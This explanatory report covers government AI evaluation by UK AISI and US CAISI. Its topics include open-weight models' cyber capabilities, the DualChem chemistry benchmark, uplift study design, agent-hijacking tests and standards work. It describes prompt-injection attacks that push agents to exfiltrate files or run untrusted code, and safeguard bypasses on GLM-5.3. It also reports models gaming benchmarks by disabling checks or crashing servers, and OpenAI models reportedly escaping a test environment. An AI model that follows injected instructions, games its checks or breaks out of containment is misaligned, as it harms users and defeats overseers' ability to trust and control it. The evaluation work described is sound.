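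AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it regarded the network result as weaker evidence. A model may stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and evaluators cannot tell which from the number of steps completed. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in it may still be unable to break into a well-protected company.

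Both institutes found GLM-5.2's cyber capability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. AISI used many of its own tasks, so its result usefully supports CAISI's, although the two bodies work closely together. AISI's estimate does not contradict CAISI's figure of 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because that figure also covers science, mathematics and reasoning. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

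In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have narrowed on the short tasks, but the evidence comes from two new models. AISI thought its figures probably understated what the open models could do, since it had made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though each attempt would probably get less far.

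### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Publishing before the weights deadline limited the assessment's coverage. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone.

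Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Earlier that month, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, and the institutes did not explain the difference. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes did not name those models, so outsiders cannot check the average.

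The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving the final step, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed out that it still set a new high for open-weight models.

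Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), NIST found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

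Anthropic made a stronger claim about GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared its ability to build complete cyber-attacks without human help to that of Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and ran these tests itself. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model supports the general direction of Anthropic's claim, but does not show that it matches Mythos Preview.

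Members of Congress used both findings. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP, which jointly investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, wrote in November that the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in cyber security. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had already called the American lead "narrow and fragile". The same article reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one ranking of general intelligence between July and September, as American companies released newer models.

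Even if Anthropic's comparison is right, the lag in months had hardly changed. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, a gap at the lower end of the range AISI had estimated in July. But by April American developers had a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so a lag of four or five months was enough to make similar capabilities available to anyone by the autumn.

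## Cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse: the tests both governments wanted

Both governments wanted tests for chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyber-attacks before either institute changed its name. Most of the misuse testing described here continued that work with harder tests or better access to models. The main exception is ordinary crime, for which Britain set up a dedicated team only in February 2025.

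### A network attack from start to finish

A short hacking task tests a single skill. The Last Ones, the simulated network attack AISI used to compare open-weight models, has 32 steps, and a model has to carry what it learns from one step to the next.

AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint, or saved version of the model, finished it in 6 of 10.

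Small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. If a model has the same probability p of completing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others, it completes all of them with probability p<sup>32</sup>.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

On these assumptions, a model could go from 3 completed attacks in 10 to 6 by cutting its failure rate at each step from 3.7% to 1.6%. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would hardly ever complete an attack, so a tester who counted only completed attacks would miss most of the progress up to that level. This is a good reason to also report the average number of steps completed.

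This arithmetic treats all steps as equally hard, but real steps are not. A model that finishes one attempt in ten should complete about 12 steps on average. Kimi K3 finished one of its ten attempts but averaged 17 steps. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but the difference would make sense if models got through the early steps easily and then stalled at a few difficult ones.

The small number of attempts also makes the improvement between April and May uncertain. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would still get at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. AISI's results are much better evidence that the model can finish the attack than that the newer version is twice as good at it.

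The first of these matters more for an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But this assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, as in AISI's simulation. On a real network, the first failure might alert somebody.

AISI had already studied this subject, but the simulation gave much more direct evidence than the expert judgements in its early cyber work. It shows what a model can do by itself. The user's skill matters less when a model can work alone, because a novice only has to start the program to use whatever skill the model has.

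### Why crime needs different tests

In its first tests, in 2025, the criminal misuse team asked models for help with crimes and recorded whether they complied. This works fairly well for openly criminal requests but less well for fraud, because a fraudster can ask the model for a polite letter from a bank without saying what it is for. The harm also depends on whether the victim believes the letter, which a tester cannot learn from the model's reply alone. AISI's separate research on persuasion could help, since it measures how people respond to what a model writes.

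AISI published its approach to child sexual abuse material in December 2025. Testing for this material also creates a legal problem. Making such an image is generally a crime in Britain, so a tester cannot ask a model for one and score the result. A tester could more safely collect indirect evidence, such as whether the developer removed abuse images from the training data or whether the model refuses written requests before it generates anything.

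AISI withheld the details of its chemical and biological research from the 2025 agenda. The American work on chemistry is easier to examine because a private company carried it out and published some of the results.

### The American testing agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement that later disappeared from the web, says CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and carry out other research. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce.

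Developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its public version refuses half of the 100 at random. A tester using the public version would see it solve about 30 and might conclude that the model was half as capable as it is. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after getting round its refusals or stealing its weights.

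Much of this was already in place under Biden. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access to models before and after release, and Biden's National Security Memorandum had ordered classified tests. The May agreements added three more large developers. NIST also wrote that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. One stated purpose was now to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Lutnick's mandate had included this, but NIST's description of the 2024 agreements had not.

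By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. This is good evidence that companies were giving the government real access. But the total includes tests from both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many there were of each. It said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", among other things, but gave no example of a change a developer had made because of a test.

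Microsoft's partnership with AISI, announced in the same week, included research on societal resilience, whereas CAISI's announcement was about national security and competition. Microsoft was helping both governments test AI, but only Britain had publicly included wider social effects.

### DualChem

Scale AI, which builds tests and testing tools for governments and businesses, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on 28 October 2026. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale had signed in February 2025 with the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) shortly before DualChem was published.

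The government chose the subject, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy. He told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that Scale had asked which area of national security to begin with, and that the idea for the partnership came from Scale's contact with the institute when it was first set up. This is only the company's account, but it is consistent with Biden having named chemical weapons as a subject for testing in 2024. DualChem is therefore better evidence that the government kept an earlier demand than that the conversion to CAISI created a new one.

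The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, including molecular design, synthesis, purification and validation. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Each question is ambiguous because a student and a poisoner might ask it in the same words. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that earlier safety benchmarks often used explicitly harmful requests.

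Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one.

Help from a model raised people's scores by 16 percentage points, a large gain that increased their scores by half. But they still scored slightly below the average model and about 19 points below the best. If they were using a strong model, they must often have failed to get the right answer from it or rejected the right answer when they got it. A benchmark score for a model alone can therefore overstate how much the model helps a person.

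Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that her team wanted to know how much a novice could gain. But someone with a chemistry degree already knows the vocabulary and can recognise some bad advice. A person with no training might gain more because they start with less, or almost nothing because they cannot follow the answer.

The comparison also depends on what participants could use when they worked without a model. FedScoop defined uplift as help beyond a person's existing knowledge, whereas AISI had defined it in 2024 as help beyond existing tools such as web search. If Scale's participants had no search engine when working without a model, some of the 16 points may come from information they could easily have found online.

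#### Seeing the risk and answering anyway

Scale also examined whether models identify questions that could have a harmful use. They often did, but still gave substantive answers in most cases. Sehwag said researchers would expect models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more often when the reverse was true, but her team did not find that pattern.

Answering most ambiguous questions may be the right policy. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask how to purify a compound intends to hurt somebody. A model that refuses everyone turns away 9,999 legitimate users to stop the one, who can then try a different model. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of a bad safeguard. The lack of any clear relationship between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that when models do refuse, they often refuse the wrong questions.

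CAISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 had exposed a similar weakness, since the model's refusals depended on the user stating a bad purpose.

The models were also poor at judging how serious a risk was, as their severity scores agreed only weakly with those of human experts. How much this counts against the models depends on how well the experts agreed with one another, because no model can closely match a panel whose members disagree.

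#### Keeping the questions secret

Fenkell said Scale had held the questions back so that models would not have seen them before. But a tester who runs a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there, and can do little to stop the developer from keeping them. In March, CAISI had begun working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

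Fenkell hoped that DualChem would be a blueprint for further tests and said Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other domains. Scale has a commercial interest in building more tests. He also said that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions, so officials would decide how much risk a score represents.

### Measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for comments by 22 February on NIST SP 2400-801, its first public draft about measuring uplift. The title of the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* explained, the order applies the term to existing technology, although technologists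 usually keep "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass people.

The American government was interested in uplift before it adopted this vocabulary. The second draft of the institute's guidance on misuse stressed marginal risk, and NIST accepted comments on it until 15 March 2025, almost two months after Trump revoked the order behind it. CAISI then wrote a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, with comments due by 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The November draft extends this work from testing models to testing what people can do with them.

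The standard design for an uplift study is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. If the groups are large, random assignment should even out differences in skill or effort, so any difference in results is probably due to the model.

#### What the control group can use

The measured uplift depends on what researchers allow the control group to use. Suppose 20% of people complete a task with no help, 35% with a search engine and 40% with a language model. The model's uplift is 20 percentage points compared with no help, but only 5 compared with search. The second figure is more useful to a government because a real attacker can already use a search engine.

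It is getting harder to compare people who use a model with people who don't. Search engines now show answers written by AI, and a participant working at home can secretly open a chatbot. If a fifth of the control group uses the model and benefits as much as the group that is supposed to have it, the measured uplift will be a fifth smaller than the true uplift. Researchers can prevent this by supervising participants in a laboratory, but that limits them to fewer people and shorter tasks.

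#### Who takes part

Participants should resemble the attackers a government is worried about. A chemistry graduate is a reasonable stand-in for someone with some scientific training, but a poor one for a complete beginner or a state weapons programme. Motivation is also hard to reproduce, because a participant paid for an afternoon may give up where a determined attacker would spend another month. Paying participants for success can help, but it doesn't give them more time.

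The number of participants matters too. When each person either succeeds or fails, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the success rates without and with the model. This gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 32% to 48%, researchers would need about 140 people in each group. (Scale's figures are average scores over many questions, which usually require fewer people.) To detect a rise from 2% to 6%, they would need about 370 in each group, although the model has tripled the success rate. The most dangerous tasks are likely to be ones at which nearly everybody fails, so they need the largest studies.

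#### What counts as success

Researchers cannot responsibly ask participants to make a nerve agent, but they can set a written test, ask for a plan that experts mark, or have participants work with a harmless substance that requires similar techniques. Written tests are the cheapest and safest option, but they miss practical skills such as noticing that a reaction has gone wrong. Working with a harmless substance tests those skills, but the substance may be easier to obtain or handle than the dangerous material.

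Researchers also have to decide how to combine results from different stages of an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the first three stages and a 2% chance at the fourth and last, because the final materials are hard to get. The overall chance of success is 0.25%. If a model raises the chance at each of the first three stages to 90% and leaves the fourth unchanged, the overall chance rises to about 1.5%. Researchers could truthfully tell a minister that the model makes success almost six times as likely, or that it adds little more than one percentage point, so a good report would give both figures.

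#### Time

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found methodological problems at every stage. The solutions they recorded included a library of standard tasks, which would make it easier to compare studies, and versioned evaluation infrastructure, which keeps a record of the exact set-up researchers used. The record matters because a developer may update a model while a study is running, and participants who start in the second month may then get better help than those who started in the first.

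Uplift studies are therefore hard to complete before a model is released. Automated tests can run as soon as a developer provides access, but researchers need time to recruit several hundred people and supervise their work. The May 2026 agreements allow CAISI to continue its assessments after release, when a longer study is more practical, but by then people who want to misuse the model could already be using it.

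## Agent security and voluntary standards

In June 2025, Lutnick gave CAISI the jobs of testing AI models and developing standards. A test result applies to one model and starts to go out of date when the developer releases the next. CAISI can use whatever testing methods work, including secret questions and the judgement of its own staff. To develop standards, it needs methods that other laboratories can repeat and apply to future models, consistent terms, and guidance for buyers without their own testers.

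Most of CAISI's requests in 2026 for research to support standards concerned the security of AI agents. A new way to trick an agent is useful to testers on its own, but people who write standards also need to know how often it works, on which tasks, and how another laboratory could measure the same thing.

### How CAISI measures agent hijacking

Hijacking works because a language model usually receives its developer's instructions and the data it processes as a single input. An attacker who can get text into that input, for example by emailing the agent's user, can write something the agent treats as an instruction.

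The US AI Safety Institute released its first experiments on agent hijacking on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office and before the institute was renamed CAISI. NIST now credits the experiments to CAISI. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, a free framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing instructions to do something harmful. The institute added harmful tasks of its own, such as running a program from an untrusted web address, sending all the user's files to a stranger, and emailing a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet.

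The strongest existing attack hijacked Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. American and British red-teamers then wrote attacks specifically for that model, and the best worked 81% of the time. A good score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure.

CAISI later built HijackEval, a private benchmark that it used in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2. The test against publicly available attacks works as follows:

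1. CAISI runs the model as an agent in a simulated workspace, with tools for handling invented emails, calendar events and documents.
2. It inserts an attack into one of these three kinds of data. The attack tries to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks.
3. It tries 31 public attacks on a development set of scenarios and picks the one that works best for each model, malicious task and kind of data.
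4. It runs the chosen attacks on a separate test set and counts how often they hijack the agent.

The attack success rate is the share of tested scenarios in which the attack hijacks the agent. Suppose CAISI tests 240 scenarios and the agent completes the malicious task in 36, a rate of 15%. If the agent completes part of the task in another 24 scenarios, and the tester counts those too, the rate rises to 25%. Two laboratories can therefore get different rates from the same results unless they agree on what counts as a hijacking.

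The separate test set prevents a subtler error, in which luck inflates the winning attack's score, because that attack is run again on new scenarios. Suppose all 31 attacks have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each on 20 scenarios. At least one attack will probably succeed in five or more of them by luck, a rate of 25% or higher. (The chance is about 75% if the attacks' results are independent.) Reporting that attack's score would make the agent look much less secure than it is.

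To adapt attacks to the model, CAISI uses an automated system that proposes one attack after another and tracks the best so far. The resulting curve shows how the attack success rate rises with the number of attacks tried, which gives a better idea of how much work an attacker would need to do. The adapted attacks also exposed weaknesses in GLM-5.2 that the public attacks had missed. However, CAISI ran the test on only one malicious task and one kind of data.

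Attackers can also try again. In the 2025 experiments, five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average in a single attempt, and CAISI reports that the average rose to 80% over 25 attempts. If each task had a 57% chance on every attempt, almost all would succeed at least once in 25 attempts, so some of the tasks must have worked very rarely. The task with the worst consequences, stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom, had a low success rate. But an attack that works 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts.

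People can find attacks that automated systems miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by the company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, which proves little about each model's security given so many attempts, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. More capable models were not consistently more secure. Attacks that beat the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones too, but not the reverse. An evaluator with little money could therefore build a useful set of attacks by concentrating on the most secure models.

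AISI also worked on the competition's results, as it had on the 2025 attacks. CAISI (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had described concrete security improvements resulting from its joint work with AISI. These reported improvements are better evidence than the scores alone that the tests are useful.

### What CAISI asked about agents

On 8 January 2026, CAISI published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which contains 24 main questions. It prioritizes nine of them for people with little time to reply. CAISI asked how to assess a particular agent's security, how to monitor the agent in use, how to undo its unwanted actions, and what information model developers should share with companies that build agents. It also asked which disclosures might help attackers.

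The call covered three kinds of risk. An attacker may manipulate an agent through the data it reads or was trained on, the underlying model may contain a backdoor, or a model may pursue the wrong objectives without any tampering. The third risk brought back part of the concern with autonomy that Lutnick had left out of his six tasks. CAISI could include it because an agent that misbehaves by itself can leak data or damage a system just as a hijacked one can. But CAISI said it did not want comments on people using agents to carry out cyber-attacks.

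Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that agents create new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. CAISI's request had asked about barriers to adoption, which probably encouraged that answer. Respondents thought that established cyber security principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

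Egan and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed CAISI's "prescient focus" on agents. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that the lack of reliable standards was a particular problem for federal agencies, which tend to avoid risk.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) lists the seven most common requests in the filings. They include giving each agent its own identity and no more access than it needs, monitoring it while it works, and having people approve its riskier actions. Only one of the seven, standardised evaluation, was for better measurement. The other six were about building safer agents, which suggests that many respondents wanted guidance on how to build agents more than they wanted test results.

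CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, before the comment period had ended. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: helping industry develop standards and keep American leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols (rules that let different programs work together), and funding or carrying out research on agent security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for instance, has to know whose agent is requesting a transfer and what the customer has allowed it to do.

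The research part gives evaluators the clearest opportunity to contribute. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) states that NIST develops security evaluations to inform protocol design and "consumer comparison". HijackEval could help with both. But buyers can use a comparison only if NIST publishes results for the products on sale, and most of HijackEval's published results so far come from reports about Chinese models.

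### How to run a benchmark, and how models cheat

On 30 January, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. It covers choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also invited comments from business managers and procurement specialists who read evaluation reports. Buyers need to know whether a test resembles the work an AI system will do, which a percentage score doesn't show.

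Researchers outside national security could use the same guidance. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into the reliability of agents, which an average score can hide. An agent that has an 80% chance of completing each task gets the same average score as one that always completes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, but a company can plan around the second agent's failures more easily because they occur on the same tasks each time.

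NIST also published a companion document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3. Suppose two models score 80% and 76% on a benchmark with 200 questions. If the tester treats the two sets of answers as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 8 points, so the higher score may be due to chance. NIST tested generalised linear mixed models on results from 22 frontier models and found that in many cases they measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better estimates make buyers less likely to pay extra for a model that is no better.

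Statistics cannot correct a score that a model got by cheating, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. In late 2025, CAISI's staff used a language model to search records of past tests for cheating, then checked the successful cases by hand. The table shows how often cheating led to a successful solution.

| Benchmark | What models did | Share of attempts |
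|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up answers to hacking challenges online | 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Found newer versions of the code, with the fault already fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that would pass only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The automatic scorer marked the task as solved because it only checked whether the server was down. In another case, o4-mini switched off a check that a program kept failing instead of fixing the program.

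These rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. They also hide differences between models. The 0.2% on SWE-Bench Verified comes entirely from o4-mini, which gained about one percentage point by passing five of 498 tasks this way. Every successful cheat that CAISI attributed to a named model was by an American model, so these loopholes may have raised American models' scores slightly relative to Chinese models' scores. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the challenge, but none guessed correctly.

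CAISI suggested that evaluators read records of what agents do, close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the task and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. The last suggestion shows what standards can add, because two laboratories may test the same model correctly and still get different scores if only one lets agents search the internet.

In August 2026, NIST asked for comments by 6 October on another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which helps organisations design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building a set of tests around an organisation's needs, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. There is a trade-off between this approach and NIST's work on benchmarks, because a hospital that designs its own test will learn more about its own work but find it harder to compare its results with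 another hospital's.

### Tests for buyers and researchers

Under an agreement announced on 18 March 2026, CAISI would do this work for GSA, the federal purchasing agency. The agreement supports USAi, a platform on which federal agencies can try out and compare AI models. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, reported that CAISI would help with guidelines for testing systems before agencies use them and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. CAISI would also help GSA choose benchmarks and test models on real federal work.

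An agency that wants to use a model to summarise letters from the public needs to know how often the model leaves out something important. It could learn almost nothing about that from CAISI's tests of hacking ability, so the agreement created demand for evaluations of more ordinary tasks. The two bodies also planned checklists for other agencies, which could spread the methods much more widely than a research report would.

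FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that it was unclear whether the partnership would also test for the "ideological biases" targeted by Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchasing. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score models or whether it would publish the results. Without that information, companies and outside researchers cannot tell which methods agencies will use to choose between products.

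Nine days later, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with data that its owners cannot share. Secrecy complicates evaluation because a developer wants to protect its model, a tester wants to keep the questions out of training data, and a hospital or government department may not be able to release its records. One approach is to run an approved test where the data are held and release only the results. CAISI (2026) hoped the research would lead to voluntary standards, and gave measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity as a possible use.

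Confidential methods could allow tests that are now impossible, because the most realistic data are often the most private. But they still require trust. If outsiders see only a final score, someone independent has to check that the questions were fair and that the software ran the right model.

Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme on 27 July. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, wrote that participation is voluntary and that NIST will expand the programme in four phases. The programme starts with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, using models that can process images and text.

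Developers do not see the data beforehand, so a model cannot score well by memorising the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* connected the launch with wider concern about testing after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. The connection is loose, because hiding test data helps against memorisation but does not stop an agent from breaking out of a test. The programme is better evidence that NIST wants to know whether AI is useful in science and public services, which CAISI's security mandate hardly covers.

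### The international network without "safety"

The standards work has also changed what the two governments do together abroad. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its stated purpose was cooperation on AI safety (*Mission statement*, 2024). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

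The network's members remained Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate the network, and presented better evaluation as a way to build public trust and thereby encourage people to adopt AI. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. CAISI had orders to oppose foreign regulation, but comparing test methods does not commit any member to regulate.

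In February 2026, the members of NAAIMES published a post on where they agreed and what remained open, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They completed their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators and builds on NIST AI 800-2, which it still cites as a draft.

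Much of the advice is about measuring fairly what a model can do. A tester may need to try several prompts, because a badly worded one can make a capable model look weak. But after enough changes, the prompt may work well only on the questions used to adjust it. NAAIMES therefore recommends adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the questions, keeping 20–30% for the final score, and using a few others for early experiments. With a 200-question benchmark, a tester might use 4 for experiments, 150 for adjusting the prompt and 46 for the final test.

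That leaves only 46 questions for the result that matters, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with a large benchmark can reserve more questions for the end.

NAAIMES uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST AI 800-2 calls "performance optimisation", and warns that some people use "benchmark" for what it calls an "evaluation". Because the terms vary, a buyer comparing two reports could easily misjudge whether the two testers had done the same thing.

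The NAAIMES document excludes tests of safeguards, AI agents, human uplift and how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. The ten members therefore started with the kind of test that is easiest to agree on, and the document does not cover most of the harder tests that Britain and the United States were running.

Some members have published separately on questions the guidance does not settle. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers from Singapore on testing whole systems rather than models alone, from Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and from France on what to do first with limited resources. The members planned to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance, so other countries may use CAISI's work on hijacking.

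### Whom the standards serve

Standards work arguably helps all evaluation, because a researcher who studies discrimination has the same problems as one who studies hacking: unclear aims, too few questions, badly chosen prompts and automatic graders that make mistakes. CAISI also released its improvements to AgentDojo as open-source code, so a university can use them without a government contract.

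The opposing worry is that standards will serve industry first, because CAISI wants industry to lead in writing them and presents them as a way to secure American "dominance". CAISI planned listening sessions on what was holding back adoption in different sectors, which will attract companies that want to sell or use agents. Companies that sell agents have a reason to support tests of hijacking, because they will lose customers if attackers can hijack their products. They have less reason to support tests of harm to people who are not their customers, such as a job applicant whom an employer's agent wrongly rejects. CAISI did ask about agents' interactions with people who are not using them directly, but only as a security question.

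Choosing tests that are easy to score could make this bias worse, even if nobody intends it. NAAIMES warns that automation can push evaluators towards things a machine can score. For example, it is harder to check automatically whether an agent treated a customer fairly over several weeks than whether it sent a forbidden email.

"Dominance" matters more for some standards than others. A company whose protocol becomes the standard may gain a lasting advantage, because its competitors have to adapt their products. A sound method of calculating an attack success rate is equally useful to laboratories in any country, so an American company gains little from the method being American. The worry about dominance is therefore stronger for the protocol part of CAISI's agent initiative than for its guidance on evaluation. The international guidance does not look like American dominance so far, because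 although it relies heavily on NIST's draft, the software it recommends comes from Britain and Singapore.

After the autumn renaming, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still gives the center the task of ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, now for "SI" instead of AI.

NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary, but if GSA turns its methods into a purchasing checklist, companies that want federal customers may have to follow them. NAAIMES points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Companies may therefore use the network's guidance to show that theirs are. It therefore matters who shapes the wording. CAISI promised to post the comments on agent security online but did not plan to publish those on NIST AI 800-2. This makes it harder to see whether civil rights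 groups or AI companies had more influence on the guidance that other governments are now building on.

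## Alignment and loss of control: British demand under a security name

AISI did more research on alignment and loss of control after Britain's shift from safety to security in February 2025. This research is about AI systems that do harm although nobody has tampered with them, whereas hijacking tests start with an attacker who turns an AI agent against its user. If Britain had simply given up safety for security, this subject should have been among the first to be dropped, because it involves no criminal, terrorist or hostile state.

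### How a misbehaving model became a security risk

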